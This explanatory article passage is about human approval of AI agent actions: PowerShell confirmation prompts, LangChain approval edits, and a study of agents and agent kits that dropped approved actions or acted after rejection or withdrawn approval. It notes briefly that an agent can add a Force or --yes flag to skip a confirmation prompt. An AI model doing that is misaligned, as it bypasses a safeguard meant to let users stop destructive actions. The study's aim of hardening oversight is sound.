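PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line program for managing computers, has long let developers rate each command's impact as low, medium or high, and let users set the level at which it asks for confirmation. Microsoft's *ConfirmImpact Enum* gives examples of low impact (marking a file as read-only) and high impact (reformatting a disk).

According to Microsoft's *Requesting confirmation from cmdlets*, PowerShell automatically prompts for confirmation only before high-impact commands, and a command is rated medium-impact unless its developer chooses another level. This keeps prompts rare, but a dangerous command gets no automatic prompt if its developer forgets to rate it. The rating reflects how destructive a command is, not how likely its values are to be wrong or whether the user specified them. Like an MCP annotation, it stays the same whatever the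 command is used on.

PowerShell's confirmation prompt names the operation and its target. In an example from Microsoft's *ConfirmPreference* (2006), PowerShell asks whether to stop the calculator program. The default answer is yes, so pressing Enter confirms the operation. The user can also choose "Yes to All". For an irreversible deletion, "no" would be a safer default, and an open question would be safer still.

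Some commands ask a second question and produce an error if nobody is there to answer it. Microsoft requires developers to provide a `Force` option that skips this question so that scripts can still run. An agent that writes the command can also add `Force`, just as it can add `--yes` to a Railway command.

Some kits for building agents let the approver correct a value instead of rejecting the whole call. LangChain, for example, offers a choice of approve, edit or reject. A developer who sees "production" in the call can change it to "staging" without explaining the mistake to the agent. But the edit screen opens with the model's values filled in, so the approver still has to notice the wrong one. The approver also can't edit a value that isn't in the call, such as the cloud company's rule on backups.

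### When a person approves only part of a request

If the host asks about items separately, the user may approve some and reject others. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents then carry out the approved items and no others.

The researchers wrote 100 cases using an online shop's customer service tools, such as tools for cancelling an order or changing an address. Three models, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, ran each case twice, once with an action approved and once with it rejected. Some cases combined approved and rejected actions. They checked the shop's records afterward instead of relying on the agents' accounts.

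The models never carried out a rejected action in 300 runs, but with only 100 runs per model, each model's true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. They left 7 of the 300 approvals unfinished. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol carried out one cancellation but asked again about another action the user had already approved. In another, it confused the address on the customer's profile with the address on the order. Asking again was sometimes reasonable, as when an exchange turned out to involve a price difference.

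The software that runs the models lost far more approvals. In three tasks, the agent proposed two cancellations and the user approved both in one reply. Google's agent kit carried out only one of the two, in every task and with every model. It made no such mistake when the user approved one and rejected the other, or approved both in separate replies. CrewAI, another kit, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions in tests that paused and resumed the work, but it carried out none of the 672 rejected actions.

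An unfinished action is usually less harmful than an unauthorized one, but not always. If a user approves cancelling two payments and the software cancels only one, the other payment still goes out.

Deng and colleagues were able to compare 59 ready-made public workflows for n8n, a program for automating office tasks. Four of them carried out the protected action even after the user clicked "Reject". Three never checked the user's answer before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video or publishing a social media post. The fourth checked the answer but recorded the rejected item as "Approved".

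Deng and colleagues chose cases because they seemed likely to cause trouble, so these figures don't measure how often approvals fail in ordinary use. But the causes are specific enough to fix. CrewAI completed all 672 approved actions after the researchers repaired how it handles resumed work.

An approval can also go out of date before the action runs. In tests with the Agno kit, a user approved a bank transfer provided that a minimum balance would remain. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the kit made the transfer anyway in all four tests with each model. In four more tests per model, the user withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one in a new message. The kit made the original transfer before it processed the message. To prevent both errors, the software would have to check for new instructions and recheck the balance immediately before sending the money.
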